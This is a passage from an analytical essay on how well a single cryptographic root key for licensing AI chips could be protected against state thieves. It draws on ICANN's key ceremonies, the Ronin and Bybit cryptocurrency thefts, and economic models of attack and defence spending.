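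ICANN normally uses the key four times a year, in a ceremony that it broadcasts live. Each site has seven crypto officers, volunteers from the internet community in different countries, and at least three must take part. The staff open one safe to get the HSM and another that holds locked deposit boxes. Each officer opens a box with a physical key and removes a smart card from a tamper-evident bag. Three cards together activate the HSM. The staff connect it to a laptop that has no hard disk, load a file of public keys and read its fingerprint aloud to check it against the one the sender supplied. The HSM signs the file, and everything goes back into the safes. ICANN publishes the script, the recordings and the logs.

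The file contains the working keys for the next three months. Verisign, which maintains the root's list of names, holds the private halves and uses them for routine signing. It changes the working key every quarter. Petrie's main off-switch circuit could not use this arrangement safely.

The officers' cards activate the root key but do not contain pieces of it. Each HSM holds the whole key, so someone who broke into an HSM would not need the officers. Seven other volunteers hold parts of the key that protects the backups, and restoring that key would take five of them.

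In February 2020 a faulty safe lock postponed a key-signing ceremony by several days. Two months later the pandemic prevented the officers from travelling, so some sent their deposit-box keys to ICANN and watched by video. The staff signed enough material for nine months instead of three, to reduce the number of ceremonies. Nothing suggests that anyone abused this, but for one day the separation between the officers and the staff depended on cameras rather than physical presence.

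Even an orderly replacement of the root key can be slow. For its first replacement, ICANN created the new key in 2016, planned to switch in October 2017, and then waited another year because some computers did not seem to have received the new public key. It scheduled the second replacement for 11 October 2026. Software that updates its root key automatically accepts a new one only after seeing it signed by the old key for 30 days, which gives ICANN time to notice and counter a thief who tries to introduce his own key. But if the old key were stolen, the same delay would leave it in force for a month.

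Nobody has reported a theft of the DNS root key, which is encouraging, but the key may not be very attractive to thieves. A thief could use it to forge addresses only for users whose traffic he could also intercept, and many networks do not check the signatures at all. The signing ceremony also works because its schedule is known months ahead. It would suit the version of flexHEG in which one signed message renews every device's licence each quarter, but it could not produce Petrie's two billion individual licences a day.

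### Ronin and Bybit

Cryptocurrency tests quorums more harshly because a thief knows in advance roughly how much a successful theft would yield. Anyone who can produce enough valid signatures can take the money, and no bank can reverse the payment.

The Ronin bridge let players of the online game Axie Infinity move cryptocurrency between Ethereum and a smaller network run by the game's developer, Sky Mavis. Nine computers called validators each held a signing key, and the bridge released money when five of them signed. On 23 March 2022 an intruder produced five signatures and took 173,600 ether and $25.5 million in a cryptocurrency tied to the dollar, a total of about $620 million. The FBI attributed the theft to the Lazarus Group and APT38, hackers who work for North Korea.

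Sky Mavis ran four of the nine validators, and the intruder reached them after tricking an employee. The fifth belonged to the Axie DAO, an organisation of the game's users. In November 2021 the DAO had allowed Sky Mavis to sign on its behalf to cope with heavy demand. The arrangement ended in December, but nobody cancelled the permission, and the intruder used it to obtain the fifth signature.

A simple calculation shows how much the quorum had lost. Suppose that an attacker has a 10 per cent chance of compromising any one organisation. If nine separate organisations had each held one key, the chance of getting at least five would have been

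Σ (from i = 5 to 9) C(9, i) × 0.1^i × 0.9^(9−i) ≈ 0.09 per cent

where C(9, i) is the number of ways to choose i keys out of nine. With four keys in one company, the attacker needs that company and any one of the other five:

0.1 × (1 − 0.9^5) ≈ 4 per cent

This is about 46 times as likely. Once the company could also sign for the fifth holder, the chance was 10 per cent, the same as with a single key. The 10 per cent is an assumption, but the comparison holds for other small figures. Security depends on the number of independent organisations an attacker must defeat, which can be far lower than the number of keys.

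Sky Mavis discovered the theft six days later, when a user could not withdraw money. It then raised the threshold to eight signatures out of nine. That made theft harder but sabotage easier, since disabling two validators instead of five would now stop every withdrawal. This would be a serious weakness in a governance root on which lawful computers depended.

On 21 February 2025, thieves took about $1.5 billion from Bybit, a cryptocurrency exchange based in Dubai, without stealing any keys. It was the largest cryptocurrency theft on record. Three people, the last of them the chief executive, Ben Zhou, approved what looked like a routine transfer from the exchange's offline store, but the instruction they signed gave the attackers control of the store. The FBI again blamed North Korea, calling the operation TraderTraitor.

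Investigators traced the deception to Safe, the company that supplied the software for preparing such transfers. The attackers had taken over a Safe developer's computer and altered the code behind the web page that the signers used. The altered page worked normally for other customers, but for Bybit it displayed the expected transfer while sending a different one for signature. The signers' keys stayed in separate hardware devices, but the devices did not display the instruction in a form a person could readily understand.

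Bybit's signers therefore all relied on one source to know what they were signing. Tromer's attack on Ozzie's phone-unlocking scheme exploited a similar weakness, since honest staff approved a request whose real effect they could not see. Rival governments sharing a quorum for flexHEG would be much more independent than Ronin's validators, but if they all inspected a proposed update with the same software, whoever controlled that software might deceive them all. Each government would need to use its own equipment to build the update from its published source code and compare the result with the proposed update. That is practical for a few updates a year but not for a stream of licences.

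These thefts came to light because the payments appeared on public ledgers and companies cannot hide missing money for long. They can't be used to estimate how often quorums fail, because nobody counts the failed attacks. Sky Mavis, a games company, also had much weaker defences than one would expect of a national authority. Still, in both cases a state patiently attacked a quorum, targeting the people and software around it rather than the cryptography.

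### Separate keys for separate batches

A maker can also limit the damage from a stolen signing key by dividing its M chips into b equal batches and giving each batch its own key. A stolen key then works on only M / b chips. With a million chips and ten batches, that is 100,000, and the maker has to replace the key for only those.

Each key needs guarding, however. Suppose the ten keys are in ten separate vaults, and each vault has a 1 per cent chance of a successful theft in a year. The chance of losing at least one key is then 1 − 0.99^10, or 9.6 per cent, against 1 per cent for a single vault. The expected number of exposed chips is 10,000 either way:

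b × 0.01 × (M / b) = 0.01 × M

Batches therefore make a total loss much less likely and a small loss more likely. They lower the expected damage only if thieves make less effort for a smaller prize, or if the owner protects each vault as well as it would have protected a single vault. An owner that spreads the same guards and money over ten vaults may increase the expected damage.

Storing all the keys in one place saves money but gives up most of the benefit of separating them. In one break-in at MSI, a thief got private keys for dozens of products, so whatever separation there was between products did not protect them. An owner who derives all the batch keys from one master key, as some card suppliers do with Ki, has the same problem. Separate keys in one HSM still help if a single key leaks through an error in use, and they make replacement easier.

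A licensing authority would have to know which batch each chip belongs to. It would also need a separate quorum for each key, or would have to let the same officials serve in several quorums. If the same officials approved signatures for all ten batches, thieves who deceived them the way Bybit's thieves deceived its signers could obtain valid signatures for every batch.

### Where each protection moves the target

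| Protection | Secrets the maker no longer needs to hold | What a thief would want instead |
|---|---|---|
| Key generated on the chip | The chips' private keys | The certificate-signing key, or a hidden weakness in key generation |
| Encrypted delivery and audited sites | None | Access to the computers where the keys are generated or stored |
| Forward secrecy | None | K, together with a position between the phone and the network |
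| Chip that only checks signatures | All per-device secrets | The signing key |
| Quorum signing | None, if the maker is not a signer | Enough signers, or the software they all rely on |
| Batch keys | None | Several signing keys, or the place that holds them all |

Only on-chip key generation and chips that just check signatures leave the manufacturer with no chip secrets to steal. Both still rely on a signing key, and its theft would affect every device that trusts it. The other protections make keys harder to steal or limit what a thief can do with them. ICANN's ceremony is the strongest of these in regular use, but it depends on there being very little to sign.

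## Estimating how much more attractive one root would be

Nobody has built a governance root, so there is no data on how hard thieves would try to steal one. Security economists model this kind of question by assuming that attackers and defenders weigh costs against gains. Following their approach, this section defines a key's attractiveness as the amount a rational thief would spend trying to get it. This definition leaves out spite, habit and mistakes, but it allows a comparison between one root and many.

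### Models of attack and defence spending

Gordon and Loeb published the best-known model in 2002. A company has a probability v of suffering a breach that would cost it L, and it can lower that probability by spending on security. Each extra million helps less than the one before, so at some point further spending costs more than it saves. According to *Investing in Cybersecurity*, an explanation of the model, the best amount is at most

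v × L / e

or roughly 37 per cent of the expected loss, for two broad classes of security measure. If a key was worth $10 billion to its owner and had an even chance of being stolen, the owner should spend no more than about $1.8 billion on protecting it.

The probability of an attack in this model does not depend on the size of the prize. That assumption is reasonable for a company worried about ordinary criminals, who attack everybody, but it does not suit a governance root, because the dispute is about how thieves would react to a bigger prize.

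Ebel and Mitra (2022), in *Economics and Optimal Investment Policies of Attackers and Defenders in Cybersecurity*, added a rational attacker, borrowing from a Cold War model of weapons deployment. Their attacker makes repeated independent attempts, each of which costs k and succeeds with probability s. For a prize V, attacking is worthwhile only if

s > 1 − e^(−k/V)

Suppose an attempt costs $100 million. If the prize is $400 million, the defender can deter a rational thief by holding the chance of success below 22 per cent per attempt. If the prize is $10 billion, the chance has to be below 1 per cent.

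Ebel and Mitra also found that as defence improves, the attacker at first spends more, because he needs more attempts to succeed, and gives up only when it improves further. With the $10 billion prize, his spending peaks when each attempt has a 2.7 per cent chance of success. He then makes about 37 attempts, spends $3.7 billion and succeeds 63 per cent of the time. They concluded that a defender facing such an attacker should generally spend substantially more than Gordon and Loeb's model implies.

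In the simpler contest models, each side spends money, and the attacker's chance of success depends on its share of the total. Economists first used the usual formula to study lobbying, and *Move Over, Prisoner's Dilemma* (2026) describes it as a good fit for cybersecurity investment. *Protecting Complex Infrastructures Against Strategic Attackers* (Hausken, 2007) applies it to bridges, monuments, computer systems and other targets that several attackers may value differently.

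### A worked example

The following calculation is an illustration and not a forecast. All its dollar figures are invented, and only the comparisons between them matter.

A key is worth V to a thief, its owner has spent c on defence, and the thief spends x. The chance of theft is

p = x / (x + c)

so the thief expects to gain

V × x / (x + c) − x

This is largest when one more dollar of spending adds exactly one dollar to the expected prize:

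V × c / (x + c)² = 1

Solving for x gives the thief's best spending, and putting that into the first formula gives the chance of success:

x = √(cV) − c

p = 1 − √(c/V)

Both results hold when V is greater than c. Otherwise, even the first dollar a thief spends returns less than a dollar, so a rational thief would not attack.

Suppose that 25 makers each have a root key worth $400 million to a thief, and each spend $100 million on defence. An authority could replace the 25 keys with one root key worth $10 billion, and protect it with either a single maker's budget or all 25 budgets combined.

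| Arrangement | Chance of theft | Thief's spending per root | Thief's spending in all | Expected loss |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 25 roots, $100 million of defence each | 50% for each root | $100 million | $2.5 billion | $5 billion |
| One root, $100 million of defence | 90% | $900 million | $900 million | $9 billion |
| One root, $2.5 billion of defence | 50% | $2.5 billion | $2.5 billion | $5 billion |

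Thieves spend nine times as much attacking the single root as attacking any one of the separate roots if the single root's defence is no stronger, and 25 times as much if the authority pools the budgets. As in Ebel and Mitra's model, thieves respond to stronger defence by trying harder, up to a point. In this formula, they do so until defence equals a quarter of the prize. Their spending therefore measures the pressure on the defenders, and has to be considered alongside the chance of theft.

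With pooled budgets, the average loss is the same for one root as for 25, but the risk of losing everything is much higher. If the thefts of 25 roots are independent, thieves will get between 8 and 17 of them about 96 per cent of the time, and the chance that they get all of them is one in 34 million. With a single root, they get everything half the time and nothing the other half. The difference would matter a great deal to a society that needed working computers to repair the damage, because after a partial loss it could fall back on the devices whose roots were still safe.

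Assuming that the thefts are independent makes separate roots look safer than they are. The intruder at MSI got keys for dozens of products in one break-in, and makers that buy the same security equipment could be breached together.

The formula also treats both sides' money as equally effective. Hausken adds an exponent, which he calls decisiveness, that sets how strongly the bigger spender is favoured. With an exponent of 2, the chance becomes

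p = x² / (x² + c²)

A root whose defence equals a quarter of the prize now falls 72 per cent of the time instead of 50. But a defence worth more than half the prize deters a rational thief, whereas the basic formula requires one worth the whole prize. Hausken associates high decisiveness with targets whose components are close together, which describes a single vault better than 25 scattered ones. If he is right, weak protection of a single root is less effective than the table suggests, and very strong protection is more effective.

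### Would thieves have this much money?

*Securing AI Model Weights* (RAND, 2024), a report on preventing the theft of AI models' trained parameters, collects figures on state hacking. The US Defense Department's 2020 budget included at least $3.7 billion for cyber operations, and North Korea allegedly spends between $400 million and $800 million a year on its own. A rich state could therefore afford to spend $900 million on an exceptional target, but North Korea probably could not, unless it gave up all its other cyber operations.

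*Threat Model*, which describes the attackers that the most secure AI systems should withstand, considers an operation by the equivalent of 1,000 experts, lasting years and costing up to $1 billion. That budget would be enough for the optimal attack on the poorly defended single root. Against the pooled defence, it would give a 29 per cent chance of success. A thief who split it among the 25 separate roots would have a 29 per cent chance at each, so on average a thief with a limited budget would do equally well against either arrangement.

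Published budgets may understate what a state can do. RAND points out that states reuse the tools and access they build many times, so one more operation costs far less than developing them did. A thief who already has those tools and access needs less new money for the same chance of success.

### Whether defence would grow with the prize

In the worked example, the chance of theft depends only on the ratio of defence to prize, so a single root is no more likely to be stolen than each separate root if its defence is 25 times as strong. Whether an authority would spend that much depends on how much of the loss it would bear.

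Suppose that the owner chooses a defence first, knowing how a thief will respond, and loses L if the key is stolen. The owner's total cost is

L × (1 − √(c/V)) + c

which is smallest at

c = L² / (4V)

An owner whose loss equals the thief's gain should spend a quarter of the prize, as the separate makers and the pooled authority do in the table. A company that would bear only a tenth of the loss should spend a hundredth as much, or $25 million for the $10 billion root, and the thief would then succeed 95 per cent of the time. If the owner's loss is at least twice the thief's gain, the owner should spend as much as the prize is worth, and a rational thief would not try.

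So who pays for the defence matters more than the number of roots. *AI Security Priorities* (2026) argues that for AI companies, too, each further layer of protection costs much more than the last, while much of the benefit goes to society. A public authority that counted everybody's losses, and whose budget reflected them, would have reason to spend far more than a chip maker.

The root would become more valuable to a thief as more devices accepted it. Ansari cites an estimate that locks on AI chips would take 18 months to four years to develop, and another four years to become sufficiently widespread. Few devices would accept the root in the early years, so an authority that based its security spending on the root's current value would protect it lightly. A thief could copy the key then and wait to use it. If the key was hardwired, chips sold in later years would still accept it, so the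 authority would have to protect the root from the first day as if every device already depended on it.

### What defence against a state requires

Spending can provide only some of the protection a root would need. RAND interviewed 32 experts and defined five classes of attacker, from amateurs to the best-resourced states carrying out their most important operations. It also defined five security levels, SL1 to SL5, each meant to withstand the corresponding class. *SL5 Standard for AI Security* (Thiergart, Tzfati and colleagues, 2026) describes SL5 only as a level that "could plausibly thwart" top-priority operations by the world's most capable institutions.

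RAND lists 38 ways to steal model weights, and the experts judged eight of them feasible only for attackers in the top two classes. The list includes stolen passwords, bribery, staff planted by a foreign service, compromised suppliers and armed break-ins. RAND concluded that strong security against one category of attack does not protect an organisation against the others. It also noted that American intelligence agencies, Google and Microsoft had suffered severe breaches despite investing heavily in security.

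These estimates are least certain for states, the attackers who matter most here. The experts largely agreed about what weaker attackers could do but disagreed about what states could do. Many of those with national security experience told RAND that the vast majority of the top-level state attacks they knew of had never become public, so the experts' scores rest partly on knowledge that outsiders cannot check.

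A signing key differs from model weights in ways that help both attackers and defenders. Weights take up terabytes, so a defender can watch for large transfers, but a key is short enough to write on a slip of paper. However, weights have to be online for customers to use the model, whereas a root that signs four messages a year could stay in a vault. In later work, RAND contrasts weights, which a company can centralise on secured servers, with research insights, which leak through conversations and documents. A key is even easier to centralise than weights because nobody needs to read it. A licensing key that signs billions of times a day would lose much of this defensive advantage.

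*AI Security Priorities* argues that private firms cannot reach SL5. It calls for physically isolated facilities at secure locations and counterintelligence help in detecting infiltrators, and says that only the government has the necessary powers. IFP's *A Sprint Toward Security Level 5* proposes a national programme covering hardware, software, staff and buildings. Both documents argue for government spending, which is a reason to stress the difficulty, but the cases from RSA to SK Telecom support their argument.

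If countries shared a root, the government protecting it could also be a threat to it. RAND assumes a foreign thief in its analysis, and warns that organisations will find security much harder if their own state's intelligence services are willing to use the state's power against them. An international authority would need guards, buildings and counterintelligence from some host country. The host could then be the attacker with the easiest access, and its rivals would know this.

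### Whether one vault is easier to guard

People who favour a single root argue that one place is easier to protect than many. The worked example leaves out this possible advantage, because it treats 25 small defences as equal to one large one.

Suppose instead that every site must spend $60 million on buildings, round-the-clock guards and specialist staff before any further spending improves its security. Each of the 25 makers would have $40 million left to spend on effective defence, and the chance of theft would rise to 68 per cent for each root. The single authority would pay the fixed cost only once and have $2.44 billion left, and its risk would be 51 per cent. The expected losses would be $6.8 billion for the separate roots and $5.1 billion for the single one.

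Each extra unit of protection may instead cost more as defences get stronger. Hausken allows for this, and according to *AI Security Priorities* it happens at the top level. If 25 times the money bought only five times the protection, the single root would have $500 million of effective defence and would be breached 78 per cent of the time.

*Attack, Defense and Contagion in Networks* (Goyal and Vigier, 2014) gives some theoretical support to the case for centralising. It models a designer who lays out a network and defends it against an adversary whose attacks spread along the links. In a wide variety of circumstances, the best design is a star with every defensive resource at the centre, though in other conditions several hubs do better. In the preprint, the adversary responds to the star by capturing the undefended outer points and using them for a joint attack on the centre. The attackers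 of Ronin and Bybit worked in a similar way, reaching the signers through an employee, an old permission and a supplier's software.

A signing authority can't protect its centre by sacrificing its edges, as the star does, because a thief who controls the people and computers around the key may not need the key.

Hausken and Levitin (2009), in *Protection vs. separation in parallel non-homogeneous systems*, assume that a defender funds separation and protection from the same budget. The owner of batch keys must likewise decide how to divide a budget between separating the keys and protecting them.

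### Whether the prize grows faster than the number of devices

The worked example makes one root worth exactly 25 times as much as a root with a twenty-fifth of the devices, but there are reasons to expect a higher ratio. A stolen Ki lets a thief listen to one subscriber, whereas a governance root might let him permit or stop computation. Stopping some computers does less damage when others can take over their work. A thief who could disable one maker's devices would cause shortages and delays, but one who could disable every maker's devices would leave the victim with nothing to switch to, and could make threats that would be hard to ignore.

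If the value of a root rose with the number of devices to the power 1.5, multiplying the devices by 25 would multiply the value by 125, to $50 billion. The pooled defence of $2.5 billion would then fail 78 per cent of the time. The authority would need to spend $12.5 billion, five times as much, to bring the chance of failure back to 50 per cent.

For some thieves, however, a single root is worth hardly more than a separate one. A company that wants to run smuggled AI chips needs licences only for those chips and has no use for the power to license every phone and car in the world. If the licences it needs are worth $400 million to it, overcoming the pooled defence would cost more than that, so the company would stay away from the single root though it would have attacked a separate one. Spies may also want only a few targets, as the group that stole Microsoft's signing key apparently did.

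The power to disable devices is therefore the factor that could make the root's value to a thief grow faster than the number of devices. A root that can only approve licences is worth much less to a hostile state than one whose signature can switch devices off. The designers control this part of V more directly than any thief's budget.

### Several rival states

A single root key for every device would interest every state with a capable intelligence service, whereas one vendor's root key mainly interests the enemies of its customers. More than one state could steal the shared key, because copying it leaves the original in place.

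Suppose that three states attack the pooled root separately and each has an even chance. The probability that at least one succeeds is

1 − 0.5³ = 87.5 per cent

Three attackers would raise the risk to each separate root by as much as the risk to a universal root, so having several attackers does not by itself make centralisation worse on average. But a universal root would face every attacker, while a company's root may have only one serious enemy. The authority would have to spend $6.3 billion, about two and a half times its pooled budget, to bring the combined risk from three states back to 50 per cent.

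Hausken's formula instead adds the attackers' spending together. This suits attackers who all want a target destroyed, since one success serves them all and each may leave the expense to the others. States that want to keep a stolen key secret can't share the work like this, so separate attempts describe theft better. For sabotage, such as destroying the authority's copies so that licences run out, Hausken's formula may fit better.

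Each attacker in Hausken's model places its own value on the target, and a rational one attacks only if that value exceeds the cost of the defence. With $2.5 billion of defence, four states that each valued the root at $2 billion would not try, while one that valued it at $10 billion would have an even chance of succeeding. The defenders would have to plan for the state that valued the root most, and they would probably not know how much it was worth to that state.

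### Falling attack costs

The formula can allow for cheaper attacks. If each dollar the thief spends achieves a times as much as before, the effect is the same as dividing the defence by a:

p = 1 − √(c / (aV))

If attacks became four times as efficient, the pooled root's risk would rise from 50 to 75 per cent, while the thief's optimal spending would fall from $2.5 billion to about $1.9 billion. Spending would then be a misleading measure of risk, because it would fall as the risk rose.

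Bono (2026), in *The Adversarial Discount*, says that the cost of attack tools that use AI has fallen dramatically. In his view, AI turns stages of an attack that used to need scarce experts, such as finding flaws and harvesting passwords, into work that anyone can scale up by buying computing power. His model assumes this fall in cost and does not measure it, so it gives no basis for choosing a value for a.

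Defenders have AI too. The Five Eyes cyber security agencies (2026), those of the United States, Britain, Canada, Australia and New Zealand, said in June that AI offers powerful tools to strengthen defence. If both sides became four times as efficient, the risk would not change. Bono expects attackers to keep some advantage because they can adapt at once, whereas defenders who find a flaw have to repair it without breaking the system or taking it out of service. Bono also finds that more spending on defence makes attackers' AI more profitable, because there is more defence for it to weaken.

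A single offline root should be less exposed to this than most targets. Its equipment has no network connection and few components, so AI has less to search for flaws, and more computing power does not yet make it easier to bribe an officer or break into a vault. A root that has to answer requests from chip owners around the clock would not have these advantages.

Bono's main result also favours a single defender in one respect. When a defender spreads effort over many points of attack and warnings at one do not help at the others, the defence of each point loses its effect as the number of points grows, but if each warning helps everywhere, the number of points does not matter. Twenty-five companies would have to share their warnings to achieve this. Bono argues that companies share too little because the benefit goes to others, though he has not proved this within his model. An authority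 with one root would see every attack on it. However, Bono notes that shared warnings cannot stop the initial break-in when it comes through a compromised supplier.

### Keys that vendors already hold

The comparison so far has been with separate roots of equal size, but a few companies already hold keys that control very many devices. Nvidia, for example, signs the firmware for its AI chips. According to Ansari, its H100 also has keys fused into it during manufacture. O'Gara and colleagues describe the supply of AI chips as highly concentrated, with Nvidia the leading designer. A thief with Nvidia's firmware-signing key would already have much of what a governance root for AI chips could offer.

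If four vendors, instead of 25, held roots worth $2.5 billion each, and each spent a quarter of that on defence, the chance of losing all four would be one in 16, against one in two for a single root. Centralising would still remove a safeguard, but a much smaller one than with 25 makers. The makers of phones, cars, home computers and servers are more numerous and varied, so a single root for all computing devices would be a bigger change.

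The model does not quite support the claim, which defenders of central keys sometimes make and Ozzie made about Apple, that a new key adds no risk to a vault that already holds a valuable one. If a vendor's existing key is worth $8 billion and its defence costs $2 billion, the risk of theft is 50 per cent. Adding a governance key worth $2 billion to the same vault raises the total prize to $10 billion, the thief's spending from $2 billion to about $2.5 billion, and the risk to 55 per cent. The expected loss rises from $4 billion to $5.5 billion, partly because the old key is now more likely to be stolen.

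Having two keys may also make the scheme less secure. If chips check licences in firmware, somebody with the vendor's signing key can install firmware that skips the check, so a thief could defeat the scheme with either key. If each key independently had a 50 per cent chance of being stolen, the chance of at least one being stolen would be 75 per cent. Petrie's circuits avoid this because their public key is fixed in the hardware and firmware cannot change it.

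The extra risk from a governance root for AI chips should be measured against the risk that vendor keys already carry, which makes it smaller than critics who start from zero assume. But vendor keys are not evidence that the absolute risk is small, because one may have been stolen without the theft becoming public.

### A thief who depends on the same root

A state whose own computers relied on the root might not dare to abuse it. Disabling devices everywhere would disable its own, and if others discovered the theft, the emergency replacement of every key would hurt its economy too. The model subtracts the expected damage to the thief from the prize. With a $10 billion prize and $4 billion of expected damage, the net prize is $6 billion, and the chance of theft from the pooled root falls from 50 to about 35 per cent.

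Dependence protects only against indiscriminate use of the key. A state that forges licences for its own secret data centre does not harm the rest of its economy. If the scheme can address individual devices, a thief can disable a rival's machines and spare his own. A state can also steal the key and keep it for a war, when it might accept damage that it would refuse in peacetime. Dependence therefore protects better against using the key than against stealing it, and an owner who discovered the theft would still have to replace the key.

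States would not remain equally dependent either. Ansari expects countries that import chips to resist any arrangement that lets a few chip-producing states switch off the importers' hardware, and China already invests heavily in making its own chips. Ansari also cites a model by Yoon and colleagues in which overly strict export controls speed up the rival's own innovation. A governance root could similarly lead the states most worried about it to build devices that did not accept it. Those states would then have less to lose from attacking the devices that did.
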